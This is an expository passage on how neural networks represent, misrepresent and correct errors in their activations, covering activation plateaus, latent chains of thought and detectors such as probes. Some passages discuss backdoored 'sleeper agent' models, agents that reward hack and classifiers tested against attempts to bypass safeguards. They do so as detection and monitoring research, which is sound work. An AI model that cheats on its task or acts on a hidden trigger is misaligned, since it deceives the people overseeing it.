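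In Ruth Millikan's theory, what a state represents depends more on the system that uses it. A frog flicks its tongue at small, dark, moving objects. The signal that triggers this helped the frog's ancestors survive when it coincided with food, so for Millikan the signal represents food, and a response to an inedible speck is an error. The signal doesn't have to be reliable, as long as it was right often enough for frogs to benefit.

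What a state is for can change while the state stays the same. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes an American vending machine that enters a particular state when it accepts a quarter. Panamanian quarter-balboas, which the US minted from the same stock, put it in the same state, and in the United States this counts as a mistake. If a company in Panama then chooses the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, accepting an American quarter becomes the mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so you can't tell which coins it accepts wrongly by inspecting its internal state, though you can detect a parity error from the string alone.

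Training seems to give language models a function, but Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that training comes in stages with different objectives, which makes it harder to say what counts as an error. For example, a model trained only to predict text may correctly predict that a forum post will repeat a popular myth. If developers later train the model to answer questions truthfully, the internal state behind that prediction may count as an error.

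### Testing for a false state

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

The last criterion can be tested. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher trains several probes to read parts of speech, then adjusts the activation until their outputs move towards "noun". The readings of probes for other properties should barely change. If the model now assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

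This makes misrepresentation testable without assuming that the network has atoms. However, the test requires labels, and properties that nobody probed may change along with the part of speech. Whether a state counts as a misrepresentation also depends on the output. In the third row of the table, correcting the false colour wouldn't improve an answer about shape, so it wouldn't count as a misrepresentation for that task.

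Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to tying representation to particular tasks and doesn't require that a representation be able to misrepresent. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto on which only the highways are correct. A driver who stays on the highways will do as well with it as with an accurate map. Someone with an accurate map can also fail reliably by always aligning it the wrong way. Both cases are good reasons not to infer from an output alone whether an internal state is true.

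*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that the misrepresentation criterion is redundant for truth, because a model that represents truth can misrepresent a claim by giving it the wrong truth value. This is correct, but it assumes we have already established that the state represents truth. If the state instead represents what most people believe, marking a popular falsehood as "true" isn't an error.

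### Whether errors can be defined at higher levels

Some writers on AI safety argue that error correction works well for hardware but can't be extended to what a neural network computes. Comparing memory with extra copies reveals a flipped bit, and a checksum reveals a data packet corrupted in transit. But a virus can arrive in intact packets, so catching it takes a different kind of check. A trained model may contain a backdoor that makes it misbehave when a certain phrase appears, even though every bit of its weights is exactly as training left it. Each level needs a new definition of an error, and the definitions become vaguer, from "differs from the original" to "isn't what the developers wanted".

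The essay *Increasingly bizarre typos?* describes a similar progression. When a network generates an image, a mistake close to the pixels spoils a small patch, while a mistake at a higher level might put an extra eye in the middle of a limb. People likewise misspell or skip words, write programs based on faulty assumptions, and hold mistaken political views for decades. According to the essay, a general definition of "error" for this kind of thought would be as hard to find as a formal specification of AI.

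Some checks can catch errors without a general definition of error. Hamming mentions telegrams that ended with a word count, which let a clerk notice a missing word without understanding the message. Anyone can check a claimed factorisation of a large number by multiplying the factors, whatever method was used to find them. *Increasingly bizarre typos?* argues that recognising an error in a thought is often much easier than having the thought, and that error correction can work whenever this is true.

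The essay also cites John von Neumann's proof that a computer made of unreliable parts can be almost perfectly reliable if each part's error rate is below some threshold. For example, suppose a part is wrong 10 percent of the time and the voting itself never fails. The majority vote of three independent copies is then wrong 2.8 percent of the time, and a majority vote among three such groups is wrong 0.23 percent of the time.

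Checks must be independent, because three copies of the same network have the same backdoor and a vote among them would return the same bad answer. Outside checks also miss some errors. A word count, for example, doesn't detect that one word has been replaced by another. The abstraction argument is therefore convincing against a single method that would catch every error, but it doesn't rule out checks for particular errors. The difficult cases are those where people can't recognise a bad result when they see it.

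### Tokens as a rounding step

Language models already have one step that resembles rounding. The residual stream holds continuous numbers from the first layer to the last, but sampling a token replaces the final vector with one entry from a fixed list. With 100,000 possible tokens, the choice carries at most about 17 bits. When a model works through a problem step by step in text, called a chain of thought, it reads each token back as a clean input.

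This doesn't erase everything, because attention can still read activations from earlier positions. But each layer reads only what lower layers have computed, so this information moves up through the layers until it reaches the top. A computation that never passes through a token can therefore have no more steps than the model has layers.

A continuous chain of thought removes this limit. In a method called Coconut, the model's final vector becomes the next input directly, with no token in between. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, compare how the two kinds of chain handle noise. If the noise is too small to change which token scores highest, choosing that token removes it completely. This follows almost directly from the definition. For a continuous chain of M steps, they give the expected squared error as

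dσ² × (1 − L²ᴹ)/(1 − L²)

where d is the number of dimensions, σ is the standard deviation of the noise that each step adds to each dimension, and L is the factor by which a step stretches an existing error. Strictly, L is the most that a step can stretch an error, so it is safer to treat the formula as an upper limit.

When L is 1, the fraction becomes M, and the formula gives the same result as the rounding example. In one dimension, noise of 0.1 per step adds up to an error of 1.0 after 100 steps. If L is 1.1, the error reaches about 3,000 by then, while if L is 0.9, it never exceeds 0.23. Zou and colleagues write that errors accumulate even when the steps are stable, but in their formula the total levels off whenever L is below 1. The case for tokens therefore depends heavily on whether networks shrink small disturbances by themselves, which researchers can measure.

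Zou and colleagues also cite accuracy figures from the original work on Coconut.

| Method | School maths problems (GSM8K) | Logic problems that need planning (ProsQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| No chain of thought | 16.5% | 76.7% |

They attribute Coconut's lower score in maths to accumulated noise. This may be part of the explanation, but Coconut may also have done less computation, since it took only about eight steps per maths problem, including the answer, compared with 25 for the written chain. The planning result shows how rounding can hurt performance. If two next steps look almost equally promising, a token commits the model to one, while a vector can keep both open.

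Several newer methods combine tokens with continuous steps. In *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide at each step whether to produce a token or feed the vector back. Their training examples kept the most important fifth of the tokens in each reasoning step and replaced every stretch between them with a single continuous step. With chains of similar length, average accuracy was higher than that of fully continuous methods, by a relative 9.6 percent on GPT-2 and 5.1 percent on a small Llama model. Keeping the important tokens also worked better than keeping random ones. This fits the idea that tokens preserve exact intermediate results, although it doesn't isolate noise as the reason for the improvement.

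Continuous steps can also help. In *TAC-CoT* (2026), adding one continuous step to each gap between explicit tokens raised average accuracy from 42.0 to 44.9 percent, and adding three raised it to 45.4 percent. If noise is the main problem, short continuous stretches should do little harm, because a token soon follows.

Choosing a token removes only errors too small to change the choice. A wrong token is still a valid vocabulary entry, so the token alone doesn't reveal the mistake, and the model continues from it. But the mistake is in a definite place, where a reader or the model may find it and try a different continuation. Random sampling also adds variation, even when the activations contain no noise. A model that gives two tokens probabilities of 60 and 40 percent will choose the less likely one 40 percent of the time.

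Another option is to round to symbols that aren't words. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) converts continuous states into discrete latent tokens, partly so that errors accumulate less. But a discrete state can only protect a result it contains. When *CALR* (2026) tested a fine-tuned version of this method, accuracy stayed near 0.53 whatever was done to the latent tokens and was still 0.51 after they were removed, so the model was answering from the question alone.

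*CALR* also tested a continuous system. Removing or randomising its states reduced accuracy from 0.43 to 0.01, but replacing them with states from a different problem left it at 0.42. The model needed states of the right general kind, but those states carried little or no information about the particular problem. Damaging such a state can therefore ruin the output, but this hardly makes the state false about the problem, because the state doesn't represent it.

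## Whether networks correct small disturbances to their own activations

Choosing a token removes small errors from a model's state, but the layers might also remove them before that. Theories of computation in superposition give a reason to expect this. If a layer stores far more features than it has dimensions, every active feature interferes slightly with many inactive ones. Unless later layers push these weak signals back towards zero, the interference could build up until the network can't distinguish active features from inactive ones. This correction would be narrower than rounding every feature to a discrete value, because a network could keep inactive features at zero and still pass on every change in the strength of an active one.

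### Rotating an activation

To test the prediction, a researcher records an activation a at an early layer and chooses a direction d. The researcher removes the part of d that points along a, which leaves d⊥, and then rotates the activation towards it by an angle α:

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ d⊥/‖d⊥‖

Rotating an activation keeps its length the same, so any effect comes from the change of direction. The researcher puts the rotated activation back into the model, runs the remaining layers, and measures how far a late activation has moved from its original value. Repeating this for many angles gives a curve of distance against angle.

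Suppose the activation is (1, 0), the direction is (0, 1), and each number stands for one feature. The table compares later layers that copy the activation with later layers that round each number to 0 or 1.

| Angle | Rotated activation | Change if later layers copy | Change if later layers round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | (0.97, 0.26) | 0.26 | 0 |
| 25° | (0.91, 0.42) | 0.43 | 0 |
| 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.77 | 1 |
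| 75° | (0.26, 0.97) | 1.22 | 1.41 |

Copying gives a nearly straight line, while rounding gives a staircase with flat stretches and sudden jumps at 30 and 60 degrees. Researchers call a flat stretch around an activation an "activation plateau".

A flat start means little without controls, and each control rules out a different mistake.

- The starting point should also be a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations. If random vectors have equally wide plateaus, the plateau has nothing to do with the states the network normally uses.
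- The direction needs a realistic comparison too. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that GPT-2 reacts much less to directions drawn evenly from the whole space than to random directions with a realistic covariance. Almost any meaningful direction would look special next to the first kind.
- A network with random weights shows what the architecture does without training.
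- The measure can create a plateau by itself. KL divergence, a standard measure of how much predicted probabilities have changed, grows roughly with the square of a small change, so even a steady change looks flat at first. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, got a step-like KL curve even when they disturbed the final layer, where no later layers remain to correct anything. Distances between activations are safer.

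### Recurrent networks that behave like finite machines

The clearest case of correction comes from small recurrent networks. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) trained networks with 20 neurons to recognise regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise while reading one symbol at a time. For example, a machine needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", to check whether a string has an even number of a's.

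During training, the researchers added noise to each neuron's input in proportion to the neuron's previous output. The neurons used the tanh function, which is steep near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. At an input of 0, the slope is 1, so noise of 0.1 changes the output by about 0.1. At an input of 3, the slope is about 0.01, so the same noise changes the output by about 0.001. Training therefore pushed the active neurons to the two ends of their range. Without the noise, a typical neuron's outputs spread over the whole range.

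In one network, four neurons stayed active and the activations formed eight tight clusters. Each input symbol moved every activation in a cluster to the same next cluster, so the researchers could write the network's transitions as a table. Merging equivalent states left a five-state machine, the smallest that recognises the language. They found the smallest machine for every language they tried. Earlier researchers had extracted such machines by laying a grid over the activations, so the states might have come from the grid rather than the network, but here the clusters were visible without a grid.

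Oliva and Lago-Fernández then used random noise to displace activations from their clusters. Within a few symbols, the activations returned almost exactly to the centres of the correct clusters. The networks also stayed perfectly accurate on strings of a million characters, although no training string was longer than 100. A standard LSTM, a more elaborate recurrent network, began to fail at around 300,000 characters on one language and much earlier on another that required it to remember the first symbol throughout.

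These networks represent discrete values and correct errors back to the right value. But the researchers added the noise that made saturation useful, and the tasks needed only a few states. Language models are normally trained without such noise, although interference may have a similar effect. Much of what they represent also varies by degree.

### Plateaus in language models

Heimersheim and Mendel ran the rotation test on GPT-2 small, using ten-token texts and disturbing the last token's activation near the start of the model. When they rotated real activations in random directions, the model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. There was no such plateau when they started from random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

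They also found that a real activation left its plateau sooner when they moved it towards another real activation than when they moved it in a random direction. This would make sense if the difference between two real activations concentrates the disturbance in fewer features. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result because of baseline effects that he and Lee reported in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024). That paper also showed that the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders, which had seemed unusually harmful to the model, no longer looked so with a better baseline.

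In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token texts, they moved an activation in a straight line from its value on one text to its value on the other, and measured how far the final layer's activation had moved at each point. In models with random weights, the curves were close to straight. As training progressed, they became flat at both ends and steep in the middle, and the middle was steeper in larger models. The flat ends are the stable regions, so these regions come from training rather than from the architecture alone.

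It is less clear what the regions represent. Changing "The house at the end of the street was very" to "… was in" gave a sharp jump, while changing "a cloud of mist" to "a cloud of dust" gave a nearly straight line. Janiak and colleagues interpret this as evidence that regions follow differences in meaning. However, in their larger sample, pairs without a jump consistently ended in the same token, while pairs with a large jump ended in different tokens. After a single layer, an activation still depends heavily on its own token, and tokens come from a fixed list. The regions may therefore partly reflect the discreteness of the input rather than concepts the network has formed. Disturbing the seventh layer of one model still gave a clear but smoother jump.

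In GPT-2, Giglemiani and colleagues found that the output changed fastest about halfway between two real activations, usually between 30 and 70 percent of the way. A decoder that always picks the nearest valid state would also switch at the midpoint. The small spread around the average, a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, suggests that the two states have similar tolerance for noise. The average would be about half anyway, because either activation in a pair could have been the starting point.

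Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, looked for the source of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. They found that the plateaus form gradually across layers, with each layer flattening them a little more and steepening the edge between them. When they froze the MLP outputs at their average over the whole path, the plateaus disappeared, while freezing the attention outputs had little effect.

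Layers that each make a small change can together produce a sharp boundary. Suppose each layer replaces a number x with 3x² − 2x³, which leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged. A value of 0.4 becomes 0.35 after one layer, 0.20 after three and 0.03 after five. By symmetry, 0.6 becomes 0.97 after five. The function shrinks differences near 0 and 1 and stretches them near 0.5, so these two inputs, which start 0.2 apart, end up 0.94 apart.

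### Single features against mixtures

A plateau shows that a network tolerates noise, but a code for features should also tolerate noise better in some directions than in others. In the rounding example with a third feature added, moving from (1, 0, 0) towards the second feature changes the output at 30 degrees. Moving towards an even mixture of the second and third features changes it at 45 degrees, because each feature receives only 71 percent of the disturbance. If a network responded only to the total size of a disturbance, its output would change at the same angle in both cases.

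Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured this difference. They rotated activations from 30 short texts at an early layer, usually in Gemma 2 9B, and recorded the median change at the second-to-last layer. For each pair of directions, they found the angle at which the change reached half the maximum of the less responsive direction. If this happens at angles α₁ and α₂ for the two directions alone, they model the angle α for a mixture by

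(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

where φ sets the proportions of the mixture. An exponent p of 2 means that mixtures and single directions have the same effect once the researchers have allowed for each direction's own sensitivity. A larger p means that mixtures have less effect. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, sin α has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as for either one alone. The last column of the table applies this factor to the median exponents.

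| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra disturbance that an even mixture needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
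| Random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

Contrastive directions are average differences between a network's activations on matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO searches without labels for directions that have a large effect on later layers. Differences between activations on random texts are the best control, because they are constructed in the same way as contrastive directions but without a shared concept.

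The exponent matters because a network in superposition has more features than dimensions. With p = 2, the response depends on a sum of squares, which can't distinguish that many directions from all the directions between them. For example, if three directions are evenly spaced in a plane, their squared dot products with a disturbance of length 1 add up to 1.5 whichever way the disturbance points.

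For contrastive directions, the median exponent stayed between 2.11 and 2.50 across six models and many changes to the layers, texts and measures. It fell steadily to 2 as the researchers rotated the directions towards random ones. But the effect is small. A network that reacted only when a single feature crossed its own threshold would need 41 percent more disturbance from an even mixture, whereas Gemma needs about 5 percent more.

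Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent p is probably higher than measured, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network that removes noise from known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with about 0.8 similarity to them. This makes their explanation possible, though the toy network has only two layers and its features are either on or off. In preliminary results, many of the directions they found by searching for the highest exponents didn't otherwise behave like features. A high exponent therefore seems necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

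### Basins around real activations

If later layers correct errors, activations should move towards the states the network normally uses. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. The researchers sent circles of activations through blocks of layers and measured how fast the output moved as the angle changed. A basin is a stretch of the circle where the output moves slowly, so the layers pull nearby activations closer together than they do in the surrounding regions.

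The comparison used two main kinds of synthetic activations. Gaussian ones had the same mean and covariance as real activations, and shuffled ones took each of their numbers from a different real activation. Real and synthetic activations both sat in basins, so the presence of a basin doesn't distinguish them. But on circles through two activations, two real ones usually had separate basins with a fast-moving barrier between them, while two synthetic ones generally shared a basin.

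Barrier height distinguished real pairs from Gaussian pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.984, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen synthetic one, so guessing gives 0.5. Since the Gaussian vectors had the same mean and covariance as the real activations, the layers must be responding to structure that these two statistics don't capture.

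Single activations also differed. Real ones usually grew in length from layer to layer, while synthetic ones tended to shrink at many layers. At the best layer of each model, this difference distinguished real from Gaussian activations with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997, but in the last layers of Llama and Qwen it was little better than chance. As the synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth approached the normal rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, and it is reasonable evidence that the layers move unusual activations into a more usual region. But a synthetic activation doesn't come from any text, so it has no correct state to return to, and a normal growth rate gives no information about its content.

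Their steering experiments connect the basins to the model's behaviour. In Llama, English and Chinese texts sat in separate basins along the direction between their average activations. The researchers chose the steering strength for each token so that its activation landed at the bottom of the Chinese basin. On web text, the model's next token was Chinese 77.9 percent of the time, compared with 74.8 percent for the best fixed strength and 82.4 percent when they picked each strength with hindsight. Knowing a basin's location therefore improves steering modestly.

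In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving only the activations of the first token of a reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into a refusal basin made the model refuse, and the activations of later tokens then entered that basin too. The later tokens are weaker evidence because the text already contained the start of a refusal by then. Finding two or three basins along a chosen direction also falls far short of identifying thousands of units.

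### Activations assembled from latents

Another way to test an inventory of latents is to build new activations from it. If an activation is just a collection of latents, any plausible combination should produce an activation that the network processes like a real one. Giglemiani and colleagues tried this in GPT-2 small with a public sparse autoencoder. Their simple method replaced each latent in a real activation with another that is active about equally often, keeping the original strengths. A structured method also tried to preserve how similar each latent's direction was to that of the strongest latent.

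They first moved real activations towards these synthetic ones in steps of equal length, and recorded the step at which the output changed fastest.

| Target | Average step of fastest change |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 |
| Structured synthetic activation | 43.5 |
| Simple synthetic activation | 49.6 |
| Random vector with matched mean and covariance | 52.5 |

The structured activations worked almost as well as real ones when used as targets. The researchers then used each kind of activation as a starting point and moved it towards random vectors. Real activations had the strongest plateaus, meaning they could move furthest before the output changed by a set amount. The structured ones had plateaus about as weak as those of random vectors, and the simple ones had even weaker plateaus. In a separate check, the autoencoder's reconstruction error appeared to explain very little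 of the difference from real activations.

This is good evidence that activations aren't arbitrary combinations of latents, at least for this layer and dictionary. It's weaker evidence against discrete units, because a code can have discrete units even if most combinations of them are invalid, as in Hamming's code. The recipes weren't based on which latents occur together, so they may have produced many combinations that no text would. The latents may also be the wrong units. Building states from latents that occur together in real texts would help distinguish these explanations. If the plateaus returned, the explanation would be that the earlier states broke the rules for combining latents.

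### Other explanations for plateaus

A plateau may have nothing to do with a code. In *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks*, a proposal for a student thesis, Nonaka (2026) points out that any continuous function has some region around each point where the output stays within a chosen distance of its value at that point, so even an untrained network has such regions. But these regions could be tiny, and continuity doesn't explain the plateaus' sharp edges, which are missing in random networks.

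Learned robustness is a more serious rival explanation for the plateaus. Many slightly different texts should lead to the same prediction, so an accurate model has to ignore the differences between them, whether or not it stores features in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus could result from this, but argue that the exponents would still show that the network favours some directions over their mixtures.

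Normalisation, which rescales activations before each block, could also hide small disturbances. Shinkle and Heimersheim tested a version of GPT-2 Large without it and got nearly identical curves. However, other researchers had made that version by fine-tuning the ordinary model, so the MLPs may have learned to do what normalisation did before. Saturation is more a possible mechanism for error correction than a rival explanation. The small recurrent networks corrected their errors through saturation, but it can also make a network insensitive for reasons unrelated to error correction.

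The shape of the plateaus is evidence against strict rounding. Giglemiani and colleagues found that the distance curve rises in a straight line before the jump, with a slope that varies from case to case, whereas strict rounding would keep it flat. Small disturbances therefore shrink without disappearing. This could be enough in practice, because a network that shrank them by a tenth in each of 30 layers would leave only about 4 percent. But small differences in strength can still get through, as they must if the network uses them.

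They also cite experiments by Jack Lindsey in which removing a latent affected the model much more than doubling it, as one would expect of an on-off unit. But dampening a latent had almost as much effect as removing it, which is hard to reconcile with a unit that tolerates changes in strength.

A network could also return disturbed activations to a curve or surface instead of a separate point. On the colour wheel, such a network would undo a push towards the centre but keep a push along the circle. Random disturbances can't easily distinguish this from a discrete code, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they point almost entirely off the surface. Researchers would need to compare disturbances along a known curve with equally large ones that leave it. If the network keeps the disturbances along the curve and suppresses the others, it corrects errors without having discrete values.

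Networks may correct small disturbances for some kinds of content but not others. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, argues that language models combine nearly discrete processing with continuous processing. English has nothing between "is" and "are", while "fast" and "swift" differ by degree. As evidence, Boleda cites a translation model in which changing one neuron turned a French verb from past to present tense, and an attention head in BERT that links "its" to its noun across five other tokens. Boleda counts a process as nearly discrete if a small part of the network handles one piece of linguistic information in an interpretable way. This is evidence that the network uses separate units, but not that those units have only a few settings. Comparing plateaus for grammatical number with plateaus for shades of word meaning would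 test that stronger claim.

In theory, learning might favour error correction even without superposition. Suppose a program runs three times and takes a majority vote, so that misreading one of its instructions once doesn't change the answer. The essay *Simple versus Short* shows that Bayesian learning favours such a program over an equally long and accurate one without this protection, because more of the slightly altered versions of the protected program still work. The essay leaves open whether ordinary network training also favours such programs. The errors it considers are in the program itself, which corresponds more closely to a network's weights than to its activations.

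### Regions defined by the network or by design

Plateaus have fuzzy borders that depend on a threshold the researcher chooses. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposes regions with exact borders. In a network with ReLU neurons, every neuron divides the space of activations into a side where it is on and a side where it is off. Two neurons can divide a plane into four regions, with the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11 showing which neurons are on. Many neurons divide the space into a vast number of regions, called polytopes, and within each one the rest of the network is a single linear map plus a constant.

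Black and colleagues suggest that a feature may be a group of neighbouring polytopes with similar maps. When they clustered activations in GPT-2 and an image network, most clusters had a clear single meaning. They also found regions with a single meaning by clustering only the on-off codes, because a code fixes roughly where an activation lies. However, the directions they extracted from the same activations with a standard technique also mostly had clear meanings, so the result doesn't favour regions over directions.

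Polytopes are much smaller than plateaus. Going from one text's activations to another's in Qwen2 0.5B, Janiak and colleagues typically crossed one plateau edge, while the gates of hundreds or thousands of neurons changed sign. A polytope also doesn't correct disturbances by itself, because its linear map shrinks a small disturbance only if it happens to compress that direction. In GPT-2 Large, Shinkle and Heimersheim found moderately more gate changes at plateau edges, so many small polytope borders may together produce one large edge. Polytopes are also only approximate in current models, which use smooth functions instead of ReLU.

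Researchers can also force a network to use discrete states. In 2023, Alex Tamkin, Mohammad Taufeeque and Noah Goodman did this with codebook features, which give chosen layers a learned list of vectors. The network replaces each activation in those layers with the sum of the few vectors most similar to it, so later layers receive only combinations from the list. A list of 100 vectors, used three at a time, allows 161,700 states. This replacement erases any disturbance too small to change which vectors are selected, producing the perfectly flat plateaus that ordinary language models lack.

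They tested the method on a network that had to follow a finite-state machine with more states than the network had neurons, and on language models with up to 410 million parameters. Activating the vector for a different state made the first network behave as if it were in that state, and activating vectors for particular topics steered the language models' text. Performance fell modestly, so a language model can work with discrete states at some of its layers. But the method discards the exact strength of a feature. A list with one vector for red would give later layers the same vector for a pale red and a vivid one, unless other entries encoded the difference.

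## Detecting errors with named parts and without them

A network that shrinks small disturbances can still settle into a false state, because a false state may be as stable as a true one. Researchers therefore build detectors that check a network's states from outside. Some detectors need a list of named parts, while others work directly on the numbers that make up the state.

| Detector | What it reads | What researchers have to supply | What it reports |
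|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A raw activation | Labelled examples | A score for one property |
| Anomaly detector | A raw activation | Examples of normal inputs | How unusual the state is |
| Natural language autoencoder | A raw activation | Two trained copies of the model | A description in sentences |
| J-lens | A raw activation | One averaged matrix per layer | A list of words |
| Selected neurons | A few neurons | A description of what to look for | A score, and which neurons fired |
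| Circuit verifier | An attribution graph | Transcoders and labelled reasoning steps | A score, and the latents involved |

### Probes on raw activations

A linear probe takes so little computation that it can check everything a model writes. In a model with eight billion parameters and 4,096 numbers per activation, the probe's single dot product adds less than a millionth to the computation for each token.

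In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Hadas Orgad and others trained probes to distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They found that most of the signal comes from the tokens that state the answer. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, a city on a river", a probe can judge the answer better from the activation at "Hartford" than from the one at the end of the sentence. They also found cases where a model encoded the right answer but consistently gave a wrong one.

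However, probes trained on one dataset often failed on another. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models don't have one universal encoding of truth. For example, suppose two numbers in an activation are warning signs of an error. The first is 1 when a name is unfamiliar, and the second is 1 when a sum skips a carry. A probe trained on trivia learns the weights (1, 0), because only the first number varies in that data. A sum with a skipped carry gives (0, 1), which scores 0, so the probe misses the error.

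Some later probes transferred better. In 2025 Oscar Obeso, Andy Arditi and others trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers. The probes also detected wrong answers to maths problems, although their training labels covered only names, dates and citations, possibly because both kinds of error tend to occur when the model is uncertain. A probe that tracks uncertainty would still miss confident mistakes. Chen's search for latents suggests that models can represent uncertainty and incorrectness separately.

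Probes can also detect misconduct. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) concerns AI agents that earn a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The researchers found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and built probes that can detect it in real time. The agent's internal state can be true even when its output is bad, because the agent may accurately represent that it is cheating.

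The labels don't always have to come from examples of the fault. Anthropic researchers studied "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appears. They built detectors from the difference between a model's activations on "yes" and "no" answers to general questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. These detectors almost perfectly separated prompts that set off the bad behaviour from prompts that didn't. But the deliberate training may have made the behaviour unusually easy to detect, so a fault that develops by itself could be harder to find.

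### Flagging unusual states

Someone has to choose a probe's target in advance, whereas an anomaly detector needs only a collection of normal activations. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance D, which measures how far an activation h lies from the average m, relative to the normal spread in that direction:

D² = (h − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − m)

Here S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose an activation has two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance. But D is 2.1 for the first point and 8.9 for the second, because the two numbers rarely have opposite signs. The detector can flag (2, −2) even if nobody knows what either number represents.

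This is a test for invalid states, and it has trouble detecting false ones. If a model has learned a popular myth, the activations involved are ordinary. Conversely, a harmless request in a rare language may produce very unusual activations.

The results also depend on how the researcher describes normal activations. The Gaussian activations of Finlayson and colleagues have the same average squared Mahalanobis distance as real ones, but the change in their length from layer to layer distinguished them from real activations.

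False alarms are a problem for any detector of rare faults. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is faulty, and a detector catches 90 percent of the faulty answers while flagging 1 percent of the good ones. In a million answers, it flags 90 faulty ones and about 10,000 good ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. A reviewer at least knows which fault to check for when the alarm comes from a probe, but not when it comes from an anomaly detector.

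In 2022 Paul Christiano and others at the Alignment Research Center proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for unusual reasons instead of unusual states. A researcher obtains an explanation of why a model behaves as it does on trusted inputs, and the detector flags any input where that explanation no longer accounts for the output. For example, a model that normally copies a calculator's result might once work out the number itself, and the answer could still look normal. This approach requires more parsing, because the explanation has to distinguish one route through the network from another.

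### Latents or raw activations

If sparse autoencoders find a network's real units, a classifier might do better on their latents than on raw activations. The encoder computes the latents from the activations, so they can't contain more information, but they may make the information easier to use.

A linear probe cannot learn a label that is true of red circles and blue squares but false of red squares and blue circles if the activation vector has just one binary entry each for red, blue, circle and square. The vectors for the two positive examples add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do those for the two negative ones, so any linear probe gives both pairs the same total score and no threshold can separate them. If there is instead a latent for each coloured shape, a linear classifier only needs to add the latents for red circle and blue square.

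In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and others tested whether latents help in practice, using 113 classification datasets. They included conditions that might favour latents, such as few labels, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. Classifiers using latents did better than ordinary ones on some datasets, but a weaker method will do better on some by luck. The researchers therefore also tested whether adding latent-based classifiers to a set of ordinary ones improved the overall results, and found that it did not do so consistently. Classifiers that combined latents across many tokens had looked promising, but simple classifiers on raw activations could achieve similar results.

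Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly disappointing results that year. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests and tested them on new kinds of prompt, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Probes on raw activations were nearly perfect. A single latent couldn't fit even the training data well, and classifiers that used several latents fitted the training data but did worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed about half the gap. The failure on new prompts counts most against latents, because a unit that represented harmful intent should have worked on those too.

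*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* is more favourable to latents. Classifiers on latents did better than probes on raw activations when little computing power was available during monitoring. When more is available, the paper recommends describing the monitoring task to the model and probing the resulting activations. Whether latents help therefore depends partly on the computing power and other methods available.

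These comparisons show that researchers can build a good detector for a labelled fault without first finding discrete units. They don't disprove that such units exist, because an autoencoder leaves out part of every activation, and a probe trained on the raw activations can use that part.

### Detectors built from neurons and circuits

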